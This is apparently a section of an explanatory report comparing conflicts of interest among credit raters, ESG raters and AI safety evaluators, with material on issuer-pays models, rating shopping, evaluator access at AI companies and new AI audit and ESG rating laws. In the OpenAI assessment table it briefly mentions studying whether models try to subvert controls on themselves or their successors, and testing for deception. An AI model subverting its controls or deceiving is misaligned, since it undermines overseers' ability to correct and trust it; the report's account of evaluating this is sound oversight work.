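Raters who share data and methods also share errors, so their ratings differ less and the issuer gains less by picking the highest. If the correlation between two raters' errors is 0.5, the overstatement falls from 0.56 to 0.40. Investors could also correct for shopping if they knew how many ratings the issuer had seen, but an issuer has no reason to tell them about the ones it rejected.

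Competition among raters helps issuers, who are the customers, by giving them more chances of an error in their favor. Skreta and Veldkamp conclude that competition would therefore make the bias worse. If investors ordered the ratings instead, the bias would shrink, but the market for information could collapse because investors could free-ride on ratings that others had bought.

Bolton and colleagues propose that issuers pay before they know the result and that every rating become public. The upfront fee weakens the rater's motive to inflate ratings, although an unhappy client can still hire a different rater next time. Publishing every rating prevents issuers from shopping for a favorable one, since investors can average the good and the bad.

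### Evidence from corporate bonds

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses S&P's 1974 switch from charging investors to charging issuers to test whether the payment model affects ratings. It examines nearly 800 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978 that both S&P and Moody's rated. Moody's charged issuers throughout, so its rating of each bond serves as a benchmark. S&P rated bonds lower than Moody's did while it still charged investors. After it began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

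S&P's ratings rose only for bonds with a greater conflict of interest, those with larger expected fees or lower credit quality. A recession would have affected both agencies, so it can't easily explain the result. S&P may have learned more from issuers once they were clients, but that doesn't explain why its ratings rose only where it had more to gain. The study doesn't prove that the higher ratings were less accurate, because S&P could have been too strict before 1974.

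*How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studies the growth of Fitch, which went from roughly one rating in ten in 1997 to roughly one in three in 2007. The paper compares industries where Fitch grew faster with those where it grew more slowly. Where Fitch grew faster, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting defaults and less correlated with the interest rates that investors demanded.

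Defenders of issuer-pays argue that reputation keeps raters honest, since an agency whose AAA bonds often defaulted would soon have no buyers for its ratings. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined Fitch's growth and allowed for lasting differences between industries, because a simple comparison would wrongly attribute high ratings to competition if Fitch happened to expand most in industries that already had them. They found no evidence that competition had inflated ratings, and took this as support for the reputation argument.

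Reputation is a more plausible safeguard for ratings of ordinary corporate bonds than for most other ratings. Thousands of companies issue bonds, so an agency can afford to lose one client, and defaults reveal which ratings were too generous.

### How mortgage securities got AAA ratings

A mortgage-backed security pays investors out of the repayments on thousands of home loans. The bank that creates it divides the payments into slices called tranches, and the holders of the top tranche get their money first. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) repeats the process with a pool of existing debts, often lower-ranking tranches of mortgage securities. Investors pay more for AAA tranches, so a bank earns more if a rating agency lets it make the AAA tranche larger.

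The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities AAA between 2000 and 2007. Only six private-sector American companies held that rating in early 2010. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

A downgrade doesn't always mean a loss. Those downgrades still show that the ratings were badly wrong, but they don't show why. The agencies might simply have shared the common belief that house prices wouldn't fall across the whole country at once, and the commission blamed faulty models as well as pressure from the banks.

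Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, found stronger evidence of inflated ratings. They compared the AAA tranches of 916 CDOs with the sizes that a leading agency's own model supported, and found that the agency had often allowed larger ones. The usual explanations didn't account for these adjustments, which were largest where the model would have allowed the smallest AAA tranches. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the CDOs with AAA ratings met only the agency's default standard for AA. Trust in a bad model wouldn't explain why the agency departed from it so often.

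Shopping doesn't explain the pattern well. If it had been the main problem, tranches rated AAA by two agencies should have been safer than those rated AAA by one, because a bank that shows only one rating may have hidden a worse one. But Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that CDO tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated AAA by only one of them. Agencies also adjusted their results upwards when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

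Ratings shopping and ratings inflation can work together, because the threat of shopping makes inflation profitable. A presentation by Skreta and Veldkamp quotes Tom McGuire, a former Moody's executive, who said that a bank unhappy with its rating "can either tweak the numbers or try its luck with a competitor".

Reputation was a weaker safeguard here than for corporate bonds. A few large banks arranged many of the deals, so offending one could cost an agency a stream of fees. The products were also too new to have a long default record, and the agencies had already earned their fees by the time one accumulated.

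### What ESG raters sell to the companies they rate

Most large ESG raters charge investors, but many may still have a conflict of interest because they belong to groups that also sell rated companies credit ratings, data, consulting or advice on improving their scores. Some sustainability raters charge rated companies directly. EcoVadis, for example, charges many of the suppliers it assesses.

*Do Commercial Ties Influence ESG Ratings?* (Li, Lou and Zhang, 2024) uses two takeovers as a test. Around 2019, Moody's bought the ESG rater Vigeo Eiris, and S&P bought RobecoSAM's ESG ratings business. Companies that already paid Moody's or S&P for credit ratings were now clients of their ESG rater's owner, without any change in their conduct.

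After the takeovers, the ESG raters raised those clients' ratings relative to other companies' ratings. The increase was larger for clients that did more business with the new owner and smaller for those with more transparent ESG disclosures, perhaps because outsiders could more easily challenge a generous score. The higher ratings helped clients issue more green bonds, but were less informative about later ESG news. That last result makes it unlikely that the new owners had simply supplied better information about their clients.

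Ownership can create a similar tie even when the rater sells the company nothing. In *The Determinants of ESG Ratings*, Tang, Yan and Yao found that a rater tended to give higher scores to companies in which its own large shareholders also held shares. If the reason is that large shareholders choose better companies, other raters should favour those companies too.

A subscriber-pays model is a poor guide to a rater's independence unless readers also know who owns the rater and what else its corporate group sells. EU rules now restrict some combinations of ESG ratings and other services.

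### Donors and AI scorecards

The best-known AI safety scorecards don't rely on fees from the companies they grade. The Future of Life Institute is funded by donations, the largest known of which came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum who has written about the dangers of superintelligent AI. Stein-Perlman worked on AI Lab Watch without funding, which avoided pressure from donors but left no money to keep the project going.

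Donors' opinions probably influence which questions the institute asks more than which company ranks first. A donor worried about superintelligence would want a domain on existential safety and would not be surprised by low grades in it. A donor worried mainly about jobs or copyright might fund a different index that could rank the same companies differently. The institute's choice of topics is legitimate if readers know about it. The greater danger is that an organisation raising money by warning about AI would find it awkward to report that the industry had become much safer.

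The institute also has ties to companies it grades. Jaan Tallinn, one of its co-founders, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Anthropic ranks first in the index. This is not evidence of bias, because outside reviewers set the grades and SaferAI also ranked Anthropic first, but the institute should disclose the tie beside the grades. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, and his company xAI got an F in the Summer 2026 edition. That grade is mildly reassuring, though an old gift puts less pressure on a rater than one it hopes to receive next year.

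### Who pays and who may publish at OpenAI

Evaluators who work inside AI companies need more than public documents, so the companies can influence them through access as well as money. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes the company's earlier terms. OpenAI offered to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in credits for its models, and some declined payment. It said payment never depended on the results, but it also reviewed and approved assessors' publications, and its contracts treated outputs of unreleased models as confidential.

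METR, a non-profit, took no payment for its review of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. This protected it from one kind of pressure, but the review still had serious limits, including a lack of time. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit at first had two days at OpenAI's offices, and six in total after later visits. They had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. Mother Jones has an interest in the matter, as its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

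In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's November agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire give them less than that.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors | Six staff for four months, with agreed models and records |
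| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | Saved versions of the model and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's internal models and systems, through Goodfire's own software |

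Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of funding. Transluce and its staff accept no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and desks. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access. Goodfire's position is different because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks much like contract work. He adds that OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. A company that might sell itself to OpenAI has a larger financial interest in the relationship than any assessment fee would create.

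The right to publish also varies. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that remain internal. The full version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can use what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently.

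OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo may interview, although Apollo can suggest names (UA.News, *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that such interviews help assessors find their blind spots, but objected that none of the four can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

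These restrictions are more serious than an ordinary fee. A paid assessor who sees everything can still write an honest report, but one who sees only what OpenAI selects may miss the main problem, even if honest and unpaid. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a report could help thieves or competitors. Assessors should also give a company time to repair a security flaw before describing it in public. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked for this condition in September.

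The best protection in the agreements is the assessors' right to explain the limits on their work. Transluce will report what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions, so readers can judge whether a favourable finding rests on a full or partial inspection. OpenAI also announced all four assessments before anyone knew the results. This makes it harder to shop for favourable ratings, because people will notice if a promised report doesn't appear, but OpenAI can still decide whom to invite next time.

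Anthropic has gone further with METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic gave the researchers company laptops and encouraged its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's publications and can request removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need its permission to publish. In November 2026, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which alarmed many people in the field. This is one sign that an evaluator can publish unwelcome findings about a company it relies on for access, although Anthropic remains free to end the arrangement.

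Developers could pay for assessments without choosing the assessor if they contributed to a common fund and an independent board assigned the work. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar board to assign credit raters to complex securities, but Congress replaced the plan with a study. Assessors assigned by a board would lose much of their reason to please a particular developer, though the board would need powers over their access to developers as well as their pay.

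### Gray Swan's two businesses

Gray Swan runs a public model tracker and also sells private evaluations to developers. Each activity can improve the other; the private work, for example, teaches its staff how models fail. But selling to developers also gives the company a reason to avoid embarrassing them, as an ESG rater has when its owner sells credit ratings to the companies the rater scores.

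Anyone with the same questions and the same model can repeat a benchmark test, which limits favouritism. But Gray Swan still chooses which benchmarks to include and how to present them. A client might also learn from a private evaluation what the public tests are like and train its next model to pass them, which would raise its public score without Gray Swan altering any results.

Developers can also shop around for private evaluations. A developer that buys three evaluations and mentions only the best could overstate its model's safety by 0.85 standard deviations, as in the bond example, even if all three evaluators are honest.

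Li, Lou and Zhang's method could in principle detect favouritism. A researcher would check whether a developer's scores rose after it became the rater's client, relative to its scores from evaluators it doesn't pay. There are so few frontier developers that only a large bias would be distinguishable from chance. Gray Swan could make the check possible by listing its developer clients beside each comparison, with the date each became a client and whether that developer had already seen similar tests.

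## When the law relies on private ratings

Writing private ratings into law or regulation, known as hard-wiring, can weaken the pressure on a rater to be accurate, whoever pays its fees. A pension fund that chooses to buy only bonds rated A or better can drop an agency whose A-rated bonds keep defaulting. But a bank that may legally hold only highly rated bonds needs the rating whether or not it trusts the agency.

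### How ratings entered American law

In 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, let banks value bonds rated BBB or better at what they had paid for them, but made them write lower-rated bonds down to market prices. A 1936 rule stopped banks from buying "speculative" securities, as defined by "recognized rating manuals". In practice this limited them to the top four grades. State insurance regulators later tied insurers' capital requirements to ratings.

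The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) followed in 1975 with its net capital rule, which makes brokers hold capital against possible losses on their securities. For a corporate bond in the top four grades, a broker had to deduct between 2% and 9% of the bond's value, depending on its maturity. For most other bonds the deduction was 15%. Anyone could have exploited this rule by setting up an agency and handing out AAA ratings, so the SEC accepted only ratings from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". It immediately recognised Moody's, S&P and Fitch. According to White's history of the agencies, it admitted only four more in the next 25 years, and by the end of 2000 mergers had reduced the list to the original three. Other regulators adopted the same list.

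Basel II, a 2004 international agreement on bank capital, spread the practice. Under its standard method, a bank multiplied each corporate loan by a risk weight that depended on the borrower's rating, and held capital worth at least 8% of the result.

| Borrower's rating | Risk weight | Capital for a $100 million loan |
|---|---|---|
| AAA to AA− | 20% | $1.6 million |
| A+ to A− | 50% | $4 million |
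| BBB+ to BB− | 100% | $8 million |
| Below BB− | 150% | $12 million |
| Unrated | 100% | $8 million |

A weak company was therefore better off with no rating than with an honest one.

American regulators required only the largest banks to adopt Basel II, but a 2001 rule had already tied capital requirements for securitised assets to ratings. A bank needed $4 million of capital to hold $100 million of ordinary mortgages, but $1.6 million to hold the same amount of AAA securities backed by such mortgages. This gave banks a reason to want the AAA rating apart from any information it provided, in the same years that agencies were inflating mortgage ratings.

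### The regulatory licence argument

Frank Partnoy, a law professor, argued in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999) that the agencies were no longer mainly selling information. They were selling "regulatory licences", meaning the right to favourable treatment under the law. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. When a rule favours highly rated bonds, issuers and regulated investors need ratings to benefit from it.
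2. They need them even if the ratings tell them nothing new, and only a few recognised agencies can supply them.
3. An agency can therefore lose its reputation for accuracy and still keep most of its customers.
4. So reputation no longer disciplines the agency.

Opp, Opp and Harris (2013) turned this into a formal model in *Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation*. An agency can pay to find out which issuers are sound, or save the money and give everyone a high rating. A simplified example shows the choice. Suppose 60 of 100 issuers are sound, screening them all costs $2 million, and an informative AAA is worth $100,000 to a sound issuer because investors then lend more cheaply. Any AAA, informative or not, also carries a legal benefit of *b*. If the agency can charge issuers the full value of the rating, and investors would still buy unscreened bonds, it earns:

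- by screening: 60 × ($100,000 + *b*) − $2 million
- by rating everyone AAA: 100 × *b*

When *b* is $50,000, screening earns $7 million and rubber-stamping $5 million. When *b* is $200,000, screening earns $16 million and rubber-stamping $20 million. The two are equal at $100,000, and above that tipping point rubber-stamping earns more. Investors in the model then know that the AAA has become meaningless, but they still want the legal benefit. Below the tipping point, Opp and colleagues find that hard-wiring can make ratings more or less informative, though it always increases the number of high ones.

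There is good evidence for the legal benefit. In 2003 the SEC recognised a fourth agency, the Canadian firm DBRS. Kisgen and Strahan (2010) found that bond yields then moved in the direction of DBRS's ratings. Borrowing costs fell by 0.39 percentage points for companies that DBRS rated one step higher than the other agencies did. Investors could already read DBRS's ratings, and only their legal status had changed, so the information in them can't explain the fall.

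Evidence that writing ratings into law lowered their quality is weaker. Behr, Kisgen and Taillard (2018) found that companies rated after the 1975 rule did worse than companies given the same grade before it. But the agencies had also recently begun charging issuers, so it is harder to say how much the rule contributed.

The third premise is the most doubtful, because ratings had some value apart from the law. In 1982 Moody's split its letter grades into finer steps, few of which mattered to regulators. Kliger and Sarig (2000) found that bond prices still rose when the finer grade was better than investors expected and fell when it was worse, so investors evidently learned something from it. This refutes the claim that ratings are only licences, but not Opp and colleagues' model, in which a rating can both inform investors and bring a legal benefit. The legal benefit may be another reason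 why concern for reputation restrained agencies less on mortgage securities than on corporate bonds. Regulated banks and insurers bought mortgage securities in bulk, so the benefit was probably a larger part of what issuers paid for.

### What happened when Congress removed ratings

Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave every federal agency a year to review its regulations that relied on credit ratings. Each agency then had to replace references to the ratings with its own standard of creditworthiness.

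| Rule | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Which bonds national banks may buy | Top four rating grades | The bank judges that the issuer has "adequate capacity" to pay |
| Brokers' capital | Ratings from recognised agencies | The broker judges that the bond carries minimal credit risk |
| Banks' capital for securitised loans | Risk weight based on the rating | A formula based on the underlying loans and the tranche's place in the queue |

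A bank may still consult ratings, but it can't rely on them alone. The replacements have drawbacks too. A bank that judges the bonds it holds has a reason to be optimistic about them, and a formula leaves out whatever it wasn't designed to measure. American banks using the standard capital rules now apply a 100% risk weight to nearly all corporate loans, so a loan to a very safe company requires as much capital as one to a risky company.

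The section binds only federal agencies. State insurance regulators still use ratings to set capital for many of the bonds that insurers hold. Private contracts use them too. A fund's mandate may forbid it to hold junk bonds, and a derivatives contract may require a company to post more collateral after a downgrade. Even the Federal Reserve used ratings to decide which companies' bonds it could buy in its 2020 emergency programme.

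*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) found no improvement in corporate bond ratings after the Act. Agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings, meaning poor grades for companies that didn't default. Markets also reacted less to downgrades, which suggests that downgrades had become less informative. The most likely reason is that agencies were protecting themselves, because the Act made them easier to sue and punish.

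The study is a poor test of Section 939A because its data end in 2012, before most of the replacement rules took effect, and because it can't separate the effects of removing ratings from those of the new liability. But it does show that punishing raters for being too optimistic can make them too cautious.

Insurance regulation is a more direct test of replacing ratings. In 2009 state regulators stopped using ratings to set how much capital insurers must hold against mortgage securities, and hired outside modellers to estimate losses. The new method was less prone to rating inflation but much more lenient. Becker, Opp and Saidi (2022) found that it left insurers with no capital buffer against unexpected losses on these securities, and that insurers became much more likely to keep those that rating agencies had downgraded.

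### Requiring an AI audit and rewarding a pass

A law can require a developer to hire an auditor, or it can give a developer some advantage if a private assessor approves of it. Both create demand for audits, but the second also creates demand for favourable ones, which is much closer to what Partnoy described.

| Instrument | Must developers hire an assessor? | Legal role of the private judgement |
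|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, the largest ones, each year from 2028 | The report goes to the state, which decides whether to seek penalties |
| California SB 813 | No | A court may consider the audit, but it doesn't settle the case |
| California AB 1405 | No | None for the developer, but only registered auditors may do the work |
| White House Accord | They have promised to | None |
| Planned industry standards body | Undecided | None unless a law adopts its standards |

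Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first American law to mandate outside audits of large AI developers. The law covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its own safety framework. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer and must get "access to all necessary materials" (DLA Piper, 2026). Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments, lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

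Illinois requires developers above a revenue threshold to be audited but lets them choose the auditor, an arrangement similar to issuer-pays ratings. Their incentive to seek a lenient opinion is modest, though, because a first penalty is at most 0.2% of that threshold. A developer with a vague framework can also pass an honest audit, so a clean report is weak evidence of safety even when the auditor is good.

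An earlier version of SB 813 was a much stronger case of hard-wiring. According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, it would have given developers a legal presumption in their favour when someone sued over a certified model. Suppose a developer faces a 1% chance of losing a $10 billion lawsuit, and certification halves that chance. The certificate is then worth $50 million to the developer even if the assessor learned nothing useful. An assessor who could sell such a certificate would face the same temptation as the agency in Opp and colleagues' model.

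The version that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 drops the presumption. By 2028 a state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", private bodies with expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to use one and the state endorses no model. In a lawsuit over harm, the fact that an audit met a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This could help either side, since a victim might cite an auditor's warnings that the developer ignored. A verifier may charge the developer market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result.

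AB 1405, signed the same day, regulates the auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit covered by the law must first register with the state. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that legislators weakened the bill's independence rules before passing it. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version bars them from conducting an audit when they have a tie that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence. It also bars them from seeking or accepting a job with the company, but only during the audit, so an auditor who hopes to be hired soon afterwards would still have a reason to be lenient.

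### The federal bill

Congress has not passed a comparable law. The main proposal in the House, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would go further than Illinois's law. Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks. For developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, licensed verifiers would also assess whether safeguards are adequate, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That requires far more judgement than checking whether a company followed its own policy.

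The bill partly answers Partnoy. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, so a verifier could not keep its legal privilege after its verifications proved inaccurate. But it would keep its licence if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This exception is fair to verifiers whose advice is ignored, but it also gives them an incentive to list every conceivable weakness. Credit agencies similarly gave more false warnings after Dodd-Frank. The government should therefore check how often warnings, as well as approvals, prove unfounded.

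The bill's future is uncertain. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the original text would stop states from imposing new audit duties on developers, while an outline co-sponsor Lori Trahan released on 19 November would preserve stricter state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

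Another bill, the American AI Security Act, would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release rather than rely on private judgement. Its sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews (MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

### Voluntary bodies that may acquire legal force

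The White House Accord, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press describes this as self-policing. A company that broke its promise would face embarrassment but no legal penalty.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027 without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, a Chinese account of that reporting, says the body would set standards for reporting incidents and accredit independent auditors. Some in the industry fear it would shut out competitors, especially developers of open models.

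*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the three companies' model is FINRA, which regulates American stockbrokers. The comparison overstates the new body's authority. Federal law requires most brokers to join FINRA, and the SEC oversees its rules, but an AI developer could leave a purely voluntary authority as soon as membership became inconvenient.

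The authority could still gain legal force indirectly. SB 813 requires California's agency to consider standards from industry bodies and AI developers when it decides who qualifies as a verifier. If the agency adopted the new authority's accreditation, the companies under assessment would help decide who may assess them, and established auditors could gain the kind of protection that three credit agencies got in 1975. However, SB 813 requires the agency to publish its criteria, whereas the SEC recognised rating agencies for three decades without formal criteria.

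## Regulation of ESG rating providers

A government can regulate how private raters behave, how much they disclose, and what they conclude. If a rater gives an oil company an A, for example, a conduct rule might bar the analyst from owning the company's shares, and a disclosure rule might require the rater to publish the weights behind the grade. A rule on conclusions would let an official change the A to a C.

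Most regimes for ESG ratings regulate raters' conduct and transparency but leave the judgement to the raters, mainly because there is no agreed right answer for an official to enforce. Investors want different things from ESG ratings, so a single approved view would suit some and mislead others. An official who could change grades would also face pressure to protect large employers, and would share the blame if a highly rated company was found to be polluting a river.

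### IOSCO's recommendations

Much of the current regulation follows advice from the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), an association of financial regulators. IOSCO published *Environmental, Social and Governance (ESG) Ratings and Data Products Providers* in 2021, when ESG raters were still outside most securities regulators' usual remit. The report made ten recommendations (Faraj, *IOSCO final report and recommendations on ESG ratings and data products providers*). They included more open methods, procedures for handling conflicts of interest, and better communication with rated companies without compromising impartiality (Manifest, *IOSCO calls for oversight of data providers*, 2021).

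IOSCO can't make law and only suggested that regulators "could consider" paying more attention to ESG ratings. The EU and the UK went further and made authorisation compulsory for rating providers.

### Who needs authorisation in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024) has applied since 2 July 2026. It defines an ESG rating as an opinion or score on environmental, social, human rights or governance matters that uses an established method and a defined scale. The definition includes ratings of a single topic and applies whatever the product is called.

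A rater established in the EU needs authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) if it publishes its ratings or sells them to EU companies, financial firms or public bodies. A rater established elsewhere is covered by the regulation only if it supplies such customers under a subscription or other contract. It can then operate if the European Commission accepts its home country's rules as equivalent, or if an authorised EU company in the same group takes responsibility for its ratings. A small foreign rater can also ask ESMA to recognise it.

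ESMA can demand documents, question staff and inspect offices without warning. It can suspend a rater, withdraw its authorisation or fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover. If the rater belongs to a group, the limit is normally 10% of the whole group's turnover. A rater with a turnover of €20 million in a group with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €200 million.

### Rules on conduct

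An authorised rater may not sell consulting, issue credit ratings or audit accounts. It may offer banking, insurance or investment services if it keeps them separate from its ratings. It may also run benchmarks, such as share indices, if ESMA accepts its safeguards.

These bans apply to the legal entity that issues the ratings, not to the whole group. Moody's or S&P can therefore own a credit rater and an ESG rater as separate companies. Li, Lou and Zhang found that this kind of tie had raised clients' ESG ratings. If such ownership creates a conflict that the rater can't manage, ESMA can order the rater to end the relationship or stop issuing ratings. ESMA's willingness to use that power will probably matter more than the bans.

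The regulation also bars analysts from negotiating fees with the companies they rate and from rating companies whose shares they own. After rating a company, analysts must wait nine months before taking a senior management job there. California's law on AI auditors has no such waiting period.

### Rules on openness

A rater must publish whether it measures risks to the company, the company's impact on others, or both. This requirement addresses the misunderstanding over MSCI's rating of McDonald's. Such a misunderstanding could affect many people, since 72% of British adults with investments or a defined contribution pension said in a 2024 survey by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) that they wanted their money to do some good as well as earn a return.

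Raters must also publish who owns and pays them, what data sources they use and how they estimate missing figures. Subscribers and rated companies get more detail, including the policy for revising historical data and an explanation when a change of method alters a rating. Such a rule would have required Refinitiv to explain to its subscribers how its 2020 decision on missing data affected each score.

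Under the regulation, raters should give separate environmental, social and governance ratings. They can still sell a combined score if they disclose the weights. With equal weights, a company that scores 80 for environment, 40 for social issues and 60 for governance gets 60 overall. An investor who cares most about workers could give social issues half the weight and the others a quarter each, which lowers the score to 55.

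Disclosing weights is useful, but ESG raters disagree far more about measurement than about weights. The requirement that raters tell subscribers the main indicators behind each score should help more with disagreements about measurement.

A rater must give a company at least two full working days to point out factual errors before it first issues the company's rating. The company can correct the name of its chairman, for example, but must not influence the method or the grade. The rater doesn't have to notify the company again before later updates.

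### Where method ends and judgement begins

The regulation forbids ESMA, the Commission and national authorities from interfering with the content of ratings or methods. The European Parliament and Council reasoned that a variety of methods serves users' different needs and promotes competition.

But methods must also be "rigorous, systematic, independent and capable of justification", and ESMA has to enforce that requirement. Suppose a rater gives carbon emissions a weight of 1% when rating coal companies' environmental impact. ESMA can presumably ask for a justification, but it can't order a weight of 30%. If it rejected every justification, it would in effect be controlling the rater's judgement. By January 2029, the Commission must report on whether the regulation, including its ban on interference, has improved the quality of ratings.

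### The first registrations

ESMA had authorised no ESG rating providers when the regulation began to apply, according to Mondaq's *ESG Ratings Regulation*. The first entries appear in ESMA's *List of registered ESG providers in accordance with the Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2026), dated 13 August, which names 13 small providers: five German, four Italian, two Austrian, one French and one Slovak. None is fully authorised, and the list shows no withdrawals.

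All 13 raters on the list use a temporary regime for small companies. A rater qualifies if it stays within two of three limits, which ESMA's *ESG Rating Providers* gives as €5 million in assets, €10 million in turnover and 50 employees. It must keep its ratings independent and publish its methods, and ESMA can inspect and fine it. But the ban on consulting and credit ratings doesn't apply, and one of the 13, Creditreform Rating, is a German credit rating agency. After three years, or sooner if it outgrows the limits, a small rater comes under the full rules and has six months to apply for authorisation.

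Larger raters already active in the EU had to apply by 2 November 2026 or stop. Those that applied can continue while ESMA decides, and fund managers can keep quoting their ratings, as ESMA's *Publication or distribution of ESG ratings by third parties* (2026) explains. ESMA has 25 working days to check that an application is complete and then at least 90 to decide. A decision on an application filed on the last day may not come until April 2027 or later, so it is too early to say how strict ESMA will be.

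### The UK, India and Japan

| | UK | India | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of regime | Compulsory authorisation | Compulsory registration | Voluntary code |
| Start | 29 June 2028 | July 2023 | December 2022 |
| Who may pay the rater | Issuers or users, if the rater controls the conflicts | Issuers or subscribers, but not both | Issuers or users, if the rater manages the conflicts |
| Control over judgement | None | Some | None |

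The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published its final rules on 3 November 2026, and raters can apply from 24 June 2027. Legal 500's *FCA Publishes Final Rules For Regulation Of ESG Rating Providers* (2026) describes duties similar to the EU's, including two business days' notice before a first rating. The rules cover ratings that are likely to influence an investment decision, and raters can't disclose a conflict of interest instead of controlling it. The FCA says it doesn't prescribe any method or view of sustainability.

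India's securities regulator, SEBI, makes each rater choose between an issuer-pays and a subscriber-pays model, so a rater can't collect fees from both the companies it grades and the investors who rely on the grades. SEBI also intervenes more than the EU or the UK in how raters reach their judgements. In 2023, its board decided that raters must consider conditions in India and other emerging markets, and must offer a "core" rating based on figures checked by an outside party.

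Japan's Financial Services Agency relies on a voluntary code. Raters that endorse it must follow its principles or explain why they don't. The code is cheap and easy to revise, but a careless rater can decline to endorse it.

### Cost, false assurance and uniform methods

Regulation may drive small raters out and leave the market to a few large ones. ESMA's fees depend on turnover, but legal advice and internal controls have large fixed costs. Late rules added to the burden. The detailed rules on separating businesses appeared on 28 July 2026 but applied retroactively from 2 July, according to Linklaters' *EU ESG Ratings Regulation resources*.

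The early evidence is mildly reassuring, since 13 small raters registered within six weeks. But the register omits any that gave up, and the 13 will face a harder test in 2029, when their regulatory relief ends. An entrenched group like the three recognised American credit agencies is also less likely to form, because the EU regulates who may supply ESG ratings but doesn't require investors to use them. An authorised rater with a poor record can therefore still lose its customers.

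A second worry is that investors will mistake authorisation for official approval of the grades. A rater could have followed every rule on conflicts and openness and still given Boohoo an AA. The regulation tries to prevent this mistake by requiring raters to state clearly that a rating is their own opinion. The FCA didn't help when it announced that its regime will "ensure reliability across the market", which is more than rules on conduct and disclosure can deliver. No large rater has been authorised yet, so nobody can measure whether investors are misled.

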